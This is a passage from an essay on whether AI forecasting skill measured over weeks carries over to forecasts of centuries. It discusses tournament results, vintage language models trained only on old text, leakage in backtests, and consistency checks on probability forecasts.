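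Chen and colleagues measured overconfidence as the amount by which a model's confidence in the answer it rated most likely exceeded its accuracy. On a subset of their questions, this was 32 percentage points for the ordinary method and 15 for LEAP. On the same subset, the difference between the methods was 13 points at the shortest horizon, 7 days, and 23 points at the longest, 60 days. They attribute this to the ordinary method continuing to commit to a single answer even when the evidence became more indirect.

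If that is right, calibration can get noticeably worse between one week and two months, and a good record at one week would not reveal it. The evidence is limited because the breakdown by horizon used only one model and that subset, and the questions at 60 days may have differed from those at 7 days in other ways. The result is also a difference between two methods, so part of the change could come from LEAP improving. Chen and colleagues leave longer horizons to future work.

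### Evidence that calibration transfers

The best argument that accuracy over weeks and months carries over to centuries is that calibration may be a general skill. A well-calibrated forecaster knows how far to trust its own reasoning, and judging that could be much the same task for an election as for a chemistry exam. Good forecasting habits, such as looking for a base rate and considering how one might be wrong, are also the same at any horizon.

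Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, tested part of this idea. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into forecasting questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Another model threw out unclear questions and removed hints that gave away the answer. The remaining 52,000 or so questions form a training set called OpenForesight. The researchers then trained small open models on it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model based on its answers so that it becomes more likely to repeat what worked.

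The model gave an answer and a probability *q* that it was right. Part of its reward was a version of the Brier score, 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. Like the ordinary Brier score, this rule is proper, so the model's expected score was highest when it stated its real probability. Chandak and colleagues also rewarded correct answers directly. Calibration got worse when they used only this direct reward, and the model stopped exploring on hard questions when they used only the Brier part.

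After training, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) came close to much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration on questions from May to August 2025, drawn from different news sources. More importantly here, its calibration also improved on popular benchmarks that differed from its training questions, and its long-term predictions became more consistent with one another.

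This is evidence that calibration transfers between subjects. But every benchmark in the study had answers that could already be checked, so it couldn't show whether calibration transfers to questions whose answers are unknown and distant. For calibration to transfer that far, whatever lets the model estimate its uncertainty about a prime minister would also have to work for institutions that don't exist yet. This kind of reinforcement learning can't train that directly, because it needs a known outcome to determine the reward, and forecasts about the year 3000 don't have one yet.

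Even if calibration transferred perfectly, discrimination might not. A calibrated AI that knew nothing useful about the next 1,000 years might forecast 0.3 for both equal shares and first claim, which would give the body no reason to prefer one over the other.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If short-range skill carried over to long-range questions, we could use it to decide whom to believe about the distant future. Researchers had a chance to try this with people in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The questions ranged from events in the next few years to human extinction by 2100. The specialists thought catastrophe more likely than the superforecasters did, especially from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability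 forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups spent four months trying to persuade each other, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed its estimates much.

Thirty-eight of the questions have resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. Everyone expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the level of progress that occurred.

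| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9% | 21% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20% | 44% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2% | 9% |

On climate technology the forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The true figure was about 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both subjects, so they were closer on AI but further off on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the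 two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute then compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't lean clearly towards high or low risk, so their record doesn't help us choose between the two camps.

The result doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range, because a score on 38 questions depends a lot on luck. If lasting skill explains only 30% of the differences in people's scores, and its true correlation with their views on risk is 0.3, the measured correlation would be about 0.3 × √0.3 = 0.16. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the institute could easily have missed a real link of this size.

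Skill could also carry over even if the correlation is zero. If the right answer lay between the two camps, the best forecasters would cluster near it and the worst would be scattered on both sides, which would produce a correlation of zero. To detect this, one would have to compare the spread of estimates at each level of accuracy, as well as their average.

A bigger problem is that when two groups make similar forecasts for the next few years, events in those years can't show which is right about the rest of the century. Karger and colleagues report that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. They think these forecasters looked for evidence that supported their views once any embarrassment was far off. That explanation is a guess about motives, but short-range results couldn't settle the disagreement even if the worried forecasters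 were right.

The next group of questions will resolve in 2030, when it will be possible to check whether people who forecast well over two or three years also did well over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. Even if accuracy over the shorter and longer periods is strongly linked, eight years is less than a hundredth of the thousand years.

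### When good forecasters make the same mistake

Todd (2026) later found a similar pattern for AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored forecasts against 18 months of developments. The public and the superforecasters underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and they did so slightly. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but he also underestimated it.

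Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, and their excellent record did not carry over to AI progress, even for forecasts only a year or two ahead. AI progress is also central to cosmic allocation, because its pace affects when anyone could settle other stars and who would do it.

Shared mistakes also limit the gain from combining forecasts. In the tournament, the median of everyone's answers was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, because people's errors partly cancelled out. But if nearly everyone is too low, the median is too low as well. Asking more forecasters of the same kind would make the median more stable but wouldn't correct the error they share.

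Forecasters can also fail in the reverse way, by predicting AI well and society less well. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, an admired set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its technical claims mostly held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but its claims about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. Nardo thinks this is because people could predict AI capabilities by extending straight lines on graphs, which doesn't work for politics. This is only one set of predictions, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that specialists could forecast the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years much better than changes of borders.

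An AI's record should therefore get more weight on the parts of the thousand-year forecast that resemble the questions it has answered. A record on elections and share prices is a little evidence of how well the AI judges institutions, and almost none of how well it judges whether star systems are easy to defend.

### Two processes with the same short-range errors

Even if subjects and forecasters were all alike, accuracy over weeks and months might still not carry over to centuries, because processes that look the same from year to year can behave very differently over a century.

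Two hypothetical quantities start at their normal level and receive a random shock of the same typical size every year. The first is a random walk, so every shock stays in it permanently. The second keeps only 95% of its deviation from one year to the next, so it tends to return to normal. For both, the best initial forecast for any future year is the normal level. The error after one year is that year's shock, which has the same typical size for both.

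The errors then grow at different rates. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the error after *h* years has a standard deviation of √*h* for the random walk. For the quantity that returns to normal it is

√[(1 − 0.95^(2*h*)) / (1 − 0.95²)],

which never rises above about 3.2.

| Years ahead | Random walk | Keeps 95% of its deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
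| 10 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 3.2 |

Suppose the largest holder of space resources usually has 40% of them, and that its share typically changes by 1 percentage point a year. If the share follows a random walk with normally distributed shocks, the probability that this holder has more than half in year 100 is about 16%. If the share tends to return to 40%, the probability is about 0.1%. But in year 1, passing half would take a shock ten times the usual size. Any sensible forecaster would give this a probability near zero and get an almost perfect score, whichever process it assumed.

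Repeating the one-year test could eventually help a judge tell which forecaster is right, because their forecasts would differ slightly once the share moved away from 40%. If the share were 44%, the random-walk forecaster would predict 44% for the next year, and the other would predict 43.8%. If the share does tend to return to 40%, the random-walk forecaster's mean squared error would be only about 2.6% higher in the long run. With a single series, the judge would need well over a century of yearly results to be reasonably sure that this difference wasn't luck.

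In the tournament, individual superforecasters and specialists did no better than a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to slow-moving variables and to unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster can do well on short-range questions like these without understanding what makes the world return to normal or drift away from it.

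Accuracy can still carry over very well to centuries if the forecaster is right about which process is at work. If a quantity does return to normal, a forecast for 1,000 years ahead is hardly worse than one for 25. For the allocation of space resources, the process depends on whether anything would pull a growing holder back, such as laws against monopoly or alliances among the smaller holders. A short-range score contains almost no information about whether anything would.

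### The thousand-year forecast as a yearly risk

The same difficulty appears if we convert the AI's forecasts into yearly chances. Suppose that in each year when nobody dominates, there is a fixed chance *r* that one holder will pass half. The probability that no one does so in 1,000 years is then (1 − *r*)^1000. For this to equal 0.6, the AI's forecast for equal shares, *r* must be about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. For it to equal 0.1, the forecast under first claim, *r* must be about 0.23%, or 1 in 430.

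So the AI's large difference between the two rules could come from a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point in the yearly risk. If the true yearly risk were 0.23% and a forecaster said 0.05%, the forecaster's expected Brier score on each one-year question would be worse by only about 0.000003, which is too little for any leaderboard to detect. A century without a dominant holder wouldn't show which risk was correct either, since its probability would be 95% at the lower risk and 79% at the higher.

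Someone could try to check such small probabilities by collecting many similar cases. Among 2,000 independent one-year questions of this kind, we would expect about one "yes" if the lower figure were right and four or five if the higher one were. An AI that has correctly predicted "no" for a few hundred unlikely events hasn't yet shown that it can tell the two probabilities apart.

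## Testing AI on a past it has not read about

We can learn very little about how well an AI forecasts centuries ahead from its short-range record, and nobody can wait for a long-range one. But if an AI made forecasts as if it were still some past date, we could score them immediately. For example, we could check a 90-year forecast from 1930 against what had happened by 2020. This method is called backtesting and is routine in finance. It only works if the forecaster doesn't know what happened, and ordinary language models have read about it.

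*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* concludes that the forecast date has to come after the model's cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. This is because a test can control which documents a model looks up, but not what the model learned in training. For a model with a cutoff of January 2026, the longest backtest that meets this requirement in December 2026 covers 11 months. The best models tend to have the most recent cutoffs, so their valid backtests are the shortest.

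### How the outcome leaks into a backtest

Leakage is when knowledge of the outcome reaches a forecaster during a backtest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens even when the forecast date is after the model's stated cutoff.

A model's stated training cutoff may be wrong. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it described a 15 November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They concede that it could have guessed the date, since in October the press was already discussing a visit.

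Search tools are another source of leakage. Web pages often carry the wrong date, and a search engine built today tends to rank pages that later turned out to matter higher than others. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the Covid pandemic.

A question's inclusion in a backtest can also reveal its answer. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A backtest in 2025 can include that question only if it has already resolved, so the answer must be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early like this, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a similar reason.

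Long backtests mostly avoid this last problem, because a question with a deadline of 1980 has resolved by now, whatever the answer was. But a forecaster tested in 2026 can infer from the test that people still exist, so no backtest can measure how well it predicts human extinction.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest way around the cutoff is to instruct a model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the models' earliest cutoff, so every model had probably read the answers. The rest had resolved after the latest cutoff. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets.

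It closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores overall, 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that models memorise heavily reported events more deeply. If so, the problem would be worse over a century, because the events people still ask about after a hundred years are the most written about.

The older questions were about as hard as the newer ones for human forecasters on Metaculus, who scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204, even though it did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions that were new to both.

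Some leaks were obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited the parliaments that had ratified the accession. But in an audit of the models' written reasoning, more than 98% of the texts didn't mention anything after the date in the instruction, and the scores were still too good. Models optimised for reasoning mentioned later events least often but had the largest remaining gap. So a judge can't rule out leakage by reading an AI's explanation of its forecast.

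Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, looked for the same problem in economic forecasts. In one prompt, they told a model that it was May 2005, gave it the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for the interest rate a year later. They also told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt gave the same figures but changed the date to February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give much the same forecasts for both dates. They ran each prompt 100 times, for 80 starting dates between 2005 and 2025.

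All three models failed the test for interest rates, inflation and growth. Their forecasts under the true and fake dates differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Given the figures for November 2008, the models forecast lower values under the true date than under the fake one because they recognised the start of a recession.

This test doesn't prove that the models used the outcome. Much of what leaked was knowledge of the years just before the forecast, which a real forecaster in 2008 would also have had. The models might also react to a date for unrelated reasons, although Eliseev and Seleznev found that this could explain only part of the difference. A version of the test that allowed knowledge up to the forecast date gave clearer evidence. In it, one model asked for a forecast from August 2008 mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices later that year.

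*SocietyBench* (2026) instead disguises the events by replacing every name and shifting every date, then asks for probabilities. This may work for a few months of news, but disguising the whole twentieth century seems close to impossible.

### How to build a model that stops in 1930

The remaining option is to train a model that has never read about the outcome. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans proposed training models only on text from before a chosen date, such as 2019, 1900 or 200 AD. One of the main reasons was backtesting, which means checking forecasts against outcomes that are already known. For example, a model trained on text up to 2019 could be given early news of the pandemic and asked to forecast the next six months, a task that human forecasters found difficult.

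Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, set the cutoff date for their model Talkie at the end of 1930 because US copyright had expired on works published up to then. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, set the cutoff for their model, TypewriterLM, at 1913, the last year before the First World War.

Levine and colleagues trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from English-language books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, was trained on 54 billion tokens, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's libraries. Evans points out that even perfectly dated text carries a "shadow of the future", because what people preserve depends on what they later care about.

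All of this text comes from scanned pages, and the scans are full of errors. In one experiment, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed only 30% as well as one trained with the same computing power on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Modern AI transcribes more accurately, but it tends to insert modern facts. Luo and colleagues also removed library stamps, web addresses and notes by later editors.

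**Learning to answer questions.** A newly trained model only continues text, so developers usually use examples written by modern people or AI to teach it to answer questions. Levine and colleagues instead taught Talkie with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias from the period. They still relied on a modern model, Claude, to rate Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they say this inevitably affected Talkie's behaviour. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, whose example answers could contain only words from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of common words such as "the".

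Later knowledge got into both models anyway. An early version of Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws. The released version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to an error in library records. The recorded date for a journal can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be dated before 1913.

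Luo and colleagues measured how much later information had leaked into the models' training data by asking them about historical events. By the more lenient of two standards, Talkie recalled 53% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. The 0.9% figure understates the leakage, because Talkie recalls only about half of the earlier events. If it recalls leaked events equally well, its training data covers roughly 1.7% of the later ones. Even a few leaked facts about the Second World War could improve its answers to many questions about the twentieth century.

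### Surprise in bits per byte

Both teams tested their models on later events by measuring surprise. A language model gives a probability to each piece of text, based on what came before it. The surprise at a piece with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, so halving the probability adds one bit. Here is a made-up example for the sentence "Peace was signed":

| Word | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
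| Peace | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| was | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| signed | 1/64 | 6 bits |

The total is 16 bits. The sentence has 16 letters and spaces, each one byte long, so the surprise is 1 bit per byte. A model that had read about the treaty might give "signed" a probability of 1/4, which would lower the figure to 0.75 bits per byte. Dividing by length makes long and short sentences comparable.

Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

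Luo and colleagues did the same with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. Surprise began to rise shortly before the vintage models' cutoffs and was higher after them. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, it stayed flat and fell slightly for recent events. This is good evidence that the vintage models lack most later knowledge, which is what the study set out to test, but it is much weaker evidence about foresight.

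### Why surprise is not a forecast

A model's surprise at a sentence depends on much more than whether it predicted the event, so Talkie's curve is not a direct measure of how foresight declines. If it were, it would be encouraging for the thousand-year forecast, because most of the loss would come in the first 40 years and little after that.

How much an event surprises a model depends partly on the wording. "The United Nations admitted Ghana" and "A league of nations admitted a new African state" can describe the same event, but the first would surprise a model from 1930 far more. Luo and colleagues found that wording has a large effect even when no historical events are involved. They had multiple-choice questions about everyday activities rewritten in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66% to 54%. The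 plateau in Talkie's curve may therefore mean only that the language used to describe 1975 and 2005 is about equally unfamiliar to it.

Surprise also depends on how common a word is. Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, trained a model on dated American texts from 1990 to 2019 and asked it to fill in the name in "President ___ made a speech today". At first it chose Obama for every year. It named the right presidents only after Duderstadt and Helm gave the four most likely names equal starting weights.

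The most serious problem is that both lists contain only events that happened, so a forecaster that considered everything likely would look excellent. To score a forecast, we need to compare the probability that the event happens with the probability that it doesn't, and we need questions about events that didn't happen as well as events that did.

Getting such probabilities from a vintage model wouldn't be hard. A researcher could ask Talkie whether Britain will leave the gold standard by 1935 and compare the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no". If these were 0.03 and 0.01, with the rest going to other replies, the forecast would be 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 75%. The researcher could then calculate a Brier score and compare it with the score of a simple rule such as "no change".

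As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such a test on world events. Levine and colleagues said in April that they would keep developing ways to measure how forecasts get worse at longer horizons. In Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy*, historians object that the announcement claims predictive ability without the evidence others would need to reproduce the experiment. The objection about evidence is fair, although Levine and colleagues call their result only an early attempt.

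*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) asked people to predict Talkie's moral judgments. *Chronologic* (2026) calculated Brier scores for Talkie, but on questions about the period covered by its training data. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. The doubt is odd because Talkie's training data included a little about the war, and it suggests that leaked knowledge doesn't always affect the forecast. But the doubt wasn't expressed as a probability, and many sensible people in 1930 shared it.

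The closest thing to a scored test comes from finance, where researchers train a separate model for each year. *DatedGPT* (2026) used models trained on text up to the end of one year to predict stock returns in the next. A portfolio based on one set of these predictions had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 3.20. The ratio rose to 3.65 when a single model trained on text up to 2024 made the predictions for every year. The difference is a rough measure of how much leakage can inflate a forecaster's results, but the horizon was only about a year.

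### Small models and little text

If someone ran the full test and Talkie did badly, we wouldn't learn much about the AI systems that people might consult about cosmic allocation, because Talkie is a weak model. On one test of common sense it was right 50% of the time, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth of its parameters. Talkie also knows far less about the world before 1931 than a current model does. On *Chronologic*'s test of knowledge of the period, Talkie's chat version scored 22.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats results from its own dated models as a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy.

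More text would help. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) trained models with fixed cutoff dates on up to 1 trillion tokens from the web, and they came close to ordinary models of similar size in common sense and language comprehension. But the web contains little text from before the 1990s. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Evans estimates that a leading model needs perhaps 50 trillion words. He suggests filling the gap with paraphrases of old documents, written by a weaker vintage model to keep modern knowledge out. The paraphrases would give a model more practice with the same facts without adding information about the period.

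The shortage gets worse as the horizon gets longer. Luo and colleagues asked five vintage models about events before each model's own cutoff, and the table shows how many they knew by the stricter standard:

| Model | Cutoff | Longest horizon testable in 2026 | Parameters | Earlier events known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 96 years | 13 billion | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 113 years | 7.2 billion | 6.2% |
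| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 126 years | 3.3 billion | 5.6% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 127 years | 0.3 billion | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 151 years | 1.2 billion | 0.0% |

Some of this is due to the size of each project rather than the amount of surviving text. Still, a model with almost no knowledge of its own past is a poor test of whether anyone could have foreseen the next 150 years.

### Questions written by people who know the answer

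A better model would still need fair questions, and the people writing them know what happened. Asking a model that knows nothing after 1913 whether Czechoslovakia will split peacefully reveals that there will be a Czechoslovakia. Paleka and colleagues found this problem even in questions about recent months. One dataset, which another team had generated from news reports, asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. Simple programs could use such clues to answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

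Questions that people asked at the time would be better, such as whether a treaty would last or a canal would open by a certain year. Old newspapers are full of them, but many would be as vague as the 1960s forecasts that Muehlhauser tried to score. Someone would still have to choose among them without favouring the ones that turned out to be important.

### The problem of one history

Even with a strong model and a thousand fair questions, the test would contain far fewer than a thousand independent trials, because many of the outcomes share causes. The Second World War, for example, affected the borders of Europe, the end of the colonial empires, the founding of the United Nations and the development of nuclear weapons. A model that happened to predict the war would do well on hundreds of questions.

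A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the scores on *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their mean is about as reliable as the mean of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a thousand questions and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 20. Ten thousand questions would also be worth about 20, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ.

Linked questions can also reward gambling. Suppose a hundred questions will all come out "yes" if there is a war and "no" if there isn't, and the evidence in 1930 supports a 50% chance of war. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25 whatever happens, where lower is better. A gambler who says 100% every time scores 0 if war comes and 1 if it doesn't. The gambler's average of 0.5 is much worse, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. Paleka and colleagues warn that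 when many AI systems take such a test, the winner may simply have made the right bet.

They recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single event determines the results. Many such periods are available for horizons of a few months. For horizons of a century, there have been fewer than six since Europeans began printing with movable type around 1450, and very little text is available to train a model for the earliest. A backtest as long as the thousand-year forecast would need a model trained only on text from before 1026, and all its questions would be about the same thousand years.

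## Checking forecasts against one another

People can find some errors in forecasts without knowing any outcomes. If an AI gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because the two must add up to 100%. A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the laws of probability, and people can check this today for questions about the year 3000. Unlike backtesting, this check gets no harder as the horizon gets longer. It is much less clear whether coherent forecasts are also accurate.

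### Two forecasts that guarantee a profit

Suppose the body choosing between the two rules also asks the AI about a longer period. Under equal shares, the AI earlier gave a probability of 0.6 that nobody dominates during the first 1,000 years, and it now gives 0.7 for 10,000 years. Anything that holds for all 10,000 years also holds for the first 1,000, so the second probability can't be higher than the first.

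A trader could exploit this mistake. A one-unit bet on an event costs the AI's stated probability and pays 1 if the event happens. The trader buys a half-unit bet on the 1,000-year event from the AI for 0.30 and sells the AI a half-unit bet on the 10,000-year event for 0.35.

| What happens | Bet on 1,000 years | Bet against 10,000 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dominates in 10,000 years | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
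| Somebody dominates, but only after year 1,000 | +0.20 | +0.35 | +0.55 |
| Somebody dominates within 1,000 years | −0.30 | +0.35 | +0.05 |

The trader makes at least 0.05 in every case. They receive 0.05 as soon as both bets are placed, and the first bet will cover any payout on the second.

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce all of them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together make a profit whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. If the set is coherent, every bet priced at these probabilities has an expected profit of zero under the shared distribution, so no combination of bets can make money in every outcome.

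The other half of the theorem is easiest to see on a graph, with the 1,000-year probability on the horizontal axis and the 10,000-year probability on the vertical axis. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the coherent pairs fill the triangle with those corners. The AI's pair, (0.6, 0.7), lies just outside it. A straight line can always separate a triangle from a point outside it, and the slope of that line determines which bets to buy and sell.

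Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence as the largest profit a trader can guarantee with total stakes of one unit. They show that this profit equals the smallest *d* for which changing each probability by at most *d* makes the whole set coherent. In the example, *d* is 0.05, because moving both numbers to 0.65 would be enough. So at any horizon, at least one of the AI's two forecasts must be off by 0.05 or more, whatever the right probabilities are.

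The two numbers in the original thousand-year forecast are automatically consistent with each other, because they are conditional on different choices and no law of probability links them. The body can test them only by asking the AI more questions.

### Ten checks and their link to accuracy

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tested whether more consistent AI forecasters are also more accurate. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024. The researchers prompted a language model to combine these into groups of logically related questions, and the AI forecasters answered each question separately.

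The table lists the ten checks. A positive correlation means that forecasters who violated the check more had worse Brier scores.

| What has to hold | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
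| "A and B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A or B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| A equals the weighted average of "A given B" and "A given not-B" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

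Some of these checks would be useful for the thousand-year forecast. The 0.6 under equal shares came from a 0.8 chance that star systems are easy to defend, a 0.7 chance of dispersed holdings if they are, and a 0.2 chance if they aren't. The weighted average of the last two is 0.6, so the forecast passes the last check. But if the AI gave 0.5 for easy defence when asked separately, the weighted average would be 0.45, and at least one of the four numbers must be wrong, though the check wouldn't show which.

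The chain rule is more promising because of its correlations and because it links short periods to long ones. The body could ask for the probability that nobody dominates in each of the next ten centuries, given that nobody had dominated before. If the AI said 0.98 every time, the probability for the whole period would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, which contradicts a forecast of 0.6. An answer of 0.95 for each century would be consistent with that forecast.

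To compare violations of different checks, Paleka and colleagues imagine a market in which prices move as the trader bets. Someone who moves the price of an event from *p* to *p*′ earns ln(*p*′/*p*) if it happens and ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. For two probabilities *p* and *q* that ought to be equal, the largest profit the trader can guarantee is

−2 ln(√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))).

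The same formula applies to the 1,000-year and 10,000-year forecasts, since the trader's best move is to bring them to the same value. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7, it gives 0.011, just above the 0.01 threshold that Paleka and colleagues use for a failure. Because the formula uses logarithms, it gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite score 0.010, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although both pairs add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1.

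The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 20 in the table and comes from only about 14 forecasters, some of which were the same model prompted in two ways. With so few forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, so most of the differences between checks could be due to chance.

Better models may also just be better at both tasks. Paleka and colleagues found that error rates on MMLU, the exam benchmark, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the two sets of questions. The ten checks combined correlated only slightly more strongly with those scores on one measure, but clearly more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66, on a second measure that compares each violation with the amount of random noise expected.

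All the models were from 2024 and often made mistakes. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models then available, failed the first check on 58% of the website questions. Today's leading models rarely fail such simple checks, so these correlations may not apply to them.

Paleka and colleagues also built a set of 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve by 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. They tested only one forecaster on the set, a version of GPT-4o. It failed the first check 49% of the time and the conditional check with the best correlation 66% of the time. They call such results the best available proxy for long-term forecasting ability, with many caveats. From January 2028, researchers could test that claim by comparing several forecasters' consistency in 2024 with their accuracy over about three years, which would improve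 on a test over a few months but still fall far short of a century.

### Why repairing forecasts doesn't always help

If inconsistency causes inaccuracy, removing it should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. For each question, their program generated a related question, asked the model both, and replaced the answers with the consistent values a trader would choose. It then repeated the process up to four times. These are the results on the news questions after four rounds, where lower is better in both columns:

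| Check enforced | Average violation of that check | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.185 |
| A and not-A | from 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.201 |
| Two wordings of A | from 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.175 |
| Weighted average | from 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.173 |

The model became more consistent on whichever check the program enforced, but accuracy improved in two cases and got worse in the third. Enforcing the first check made the model less consistent overall, raising the average violation across all ten checks from 0.030 to 0.046. Paleka and colleagues conclude that enforcing consistency doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

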